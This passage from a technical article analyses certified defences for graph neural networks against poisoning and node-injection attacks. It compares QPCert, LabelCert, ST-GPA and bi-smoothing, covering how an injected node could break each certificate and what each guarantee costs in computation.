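Suppose an attacker adds one node with no edges and no label, so ρ = 1 and τ = 0. In PGNNCert this node is harmless, because it sends no messages and isn't in the training set. In ST-GPA, every network gets the features of every node, including the new one. The attacker can give it large feature values that make the first-stage networks very confident of its class. The node then ranks near the top when the defender chooses pseudo-edges, and gains neighbours in every subgraph. With 20 times as many pseudo-edges as Cora-ML has real ones, an average paper in the dataset gains about 114 neighbours.

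The injected node can therefore alter all 800 votes, while the certificate covers changes to at most 400. The label version fails in a similar way, because the new node's prediction can be among the 50 most confident, which adds the node to every network's training set with a pseudo-label. If the node has even one real edge, it also sends messages in all the networks, since this version doesn't split the edges.

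The rest of the method would extend to new nodes. Suppose the defender splits both labels and edges but adds no pseudo-labels or pseudo-edges, and isolated nodes have no effect on the random choices in training. The new node's features decide which networks receive its label and edges, but each still goes to only one. A labelled fake node with τ edges can then alter at most τ + 1 votes, and a prediction is safe if

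$$\rho(\tau+1)\le P,$$

where P is half the lead. For 250 networks with a unanimous vote, P is 125, so at τ = 5 the defender could certify against 20 labelled fake nodes, or 25 unlabelled ones. Unlike PGNNCert's, this guarantee would cover nodes with false labels. But on Pubmed, each network would have about 24 labels and 177 edges for 19,717 papers, which is the problem that ST-GPA set out to solve.

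A platform with a list of trusted accounts could allow pseudo-labels and pseudo-edges only among them. Fake accounts would then stay isolated wherever they had no real edges, and the bound would hold again. The accuracy of this version is unknown.

### A new row in the kernel

LabelCert can't cover injected nodes because it treats $Q$ as fixed, and a new node changes $Q$. The kernel of a GCN is built from the dot products of the nodes' averaged features. In the three-paper example at the start, the dot product of paper t's averaged features with themselves is 1. After the fake paper with features (0, 4) links to t, t's averaged features become (0.827, 1.414), and the dot product rises to 2.68. If the fake paper's physics value were 400, the dot product would be about 20,000.

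QPCert allows $Q$ to vary only between finite bounds, which don't exist if the attacker can choose any features. Limiting the features would restore the bounds, but they would probably be very loose because they would still have to cover every way of connecting the new node, including a direct link to any target. In 2024, Gosch and colleagues left changes to the graph's structure as an open problem and classed node injection as a separate type of attack.

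A labelled fake node would also add a term to the sum for $p_t$, with its own weight α and its own entries in $Q$. Changing an existing label adds no term, so a certificate against false labels doesn't cover adding a labelled fake node, even one with ordinary features.

### What each guarantee costs

The table compares the three methods. The times for QPCert and LabelCert are for one paper on two processor cores, and the time for ST-GPA is for training 80 networks one after another on a single graphics card.

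| Method | Attacker changes | Guarantee | Networks covered | Time on Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPCert | Features | Lower bound | Very wide | 1 minute to 10 hours per paper |
| LabelCert | Labels | Exact | Very wide | About 20 minutes per paper |
| ST-GPA | Labels, edges or both | Lower bound | Any | About 9 minutes for all papers |

The LabelCert time is for a faster version that gives only a lower bound, because the exact version was too slow for Cora-ML's seven classes. Certifying the 843 test papers in the ST-GPA experiments at 20 minutes each would take nearly 12 days. The main obstacle is the number of training labels, and Gosch and colleagues put LabelCert's limit at 100 to 200 labels.

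QPCert and LabelCert also assume infinitely wide networks, which is a serious restriction. For a real network, their guarantees hold only with a probability that approaches 1 as the layers get wider. Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate how wide the layers must be, because the theory leaves the constants unspecified. The GCNs in the ST-GPA tests were narrow, with eight hidden units.

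In return, these two methods certify a single network that learns from the whole graph, and can show which designs are more robust. ST-GPA treats the network as a black box, so it also works with newer models such as graph transformers, but it certifies only the vote. Its label version took about 41 seconds per network on ogbn-arxiv, a graph of 169,343 papers. The pseudo-edges made the edge version too slow to be practical on that graph.

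Node-aware bi-smoothing is also a black-box method. It requires training 1,000 networks to certify against poisoning, but its guarantee covers injected nodes, including those with false labels.
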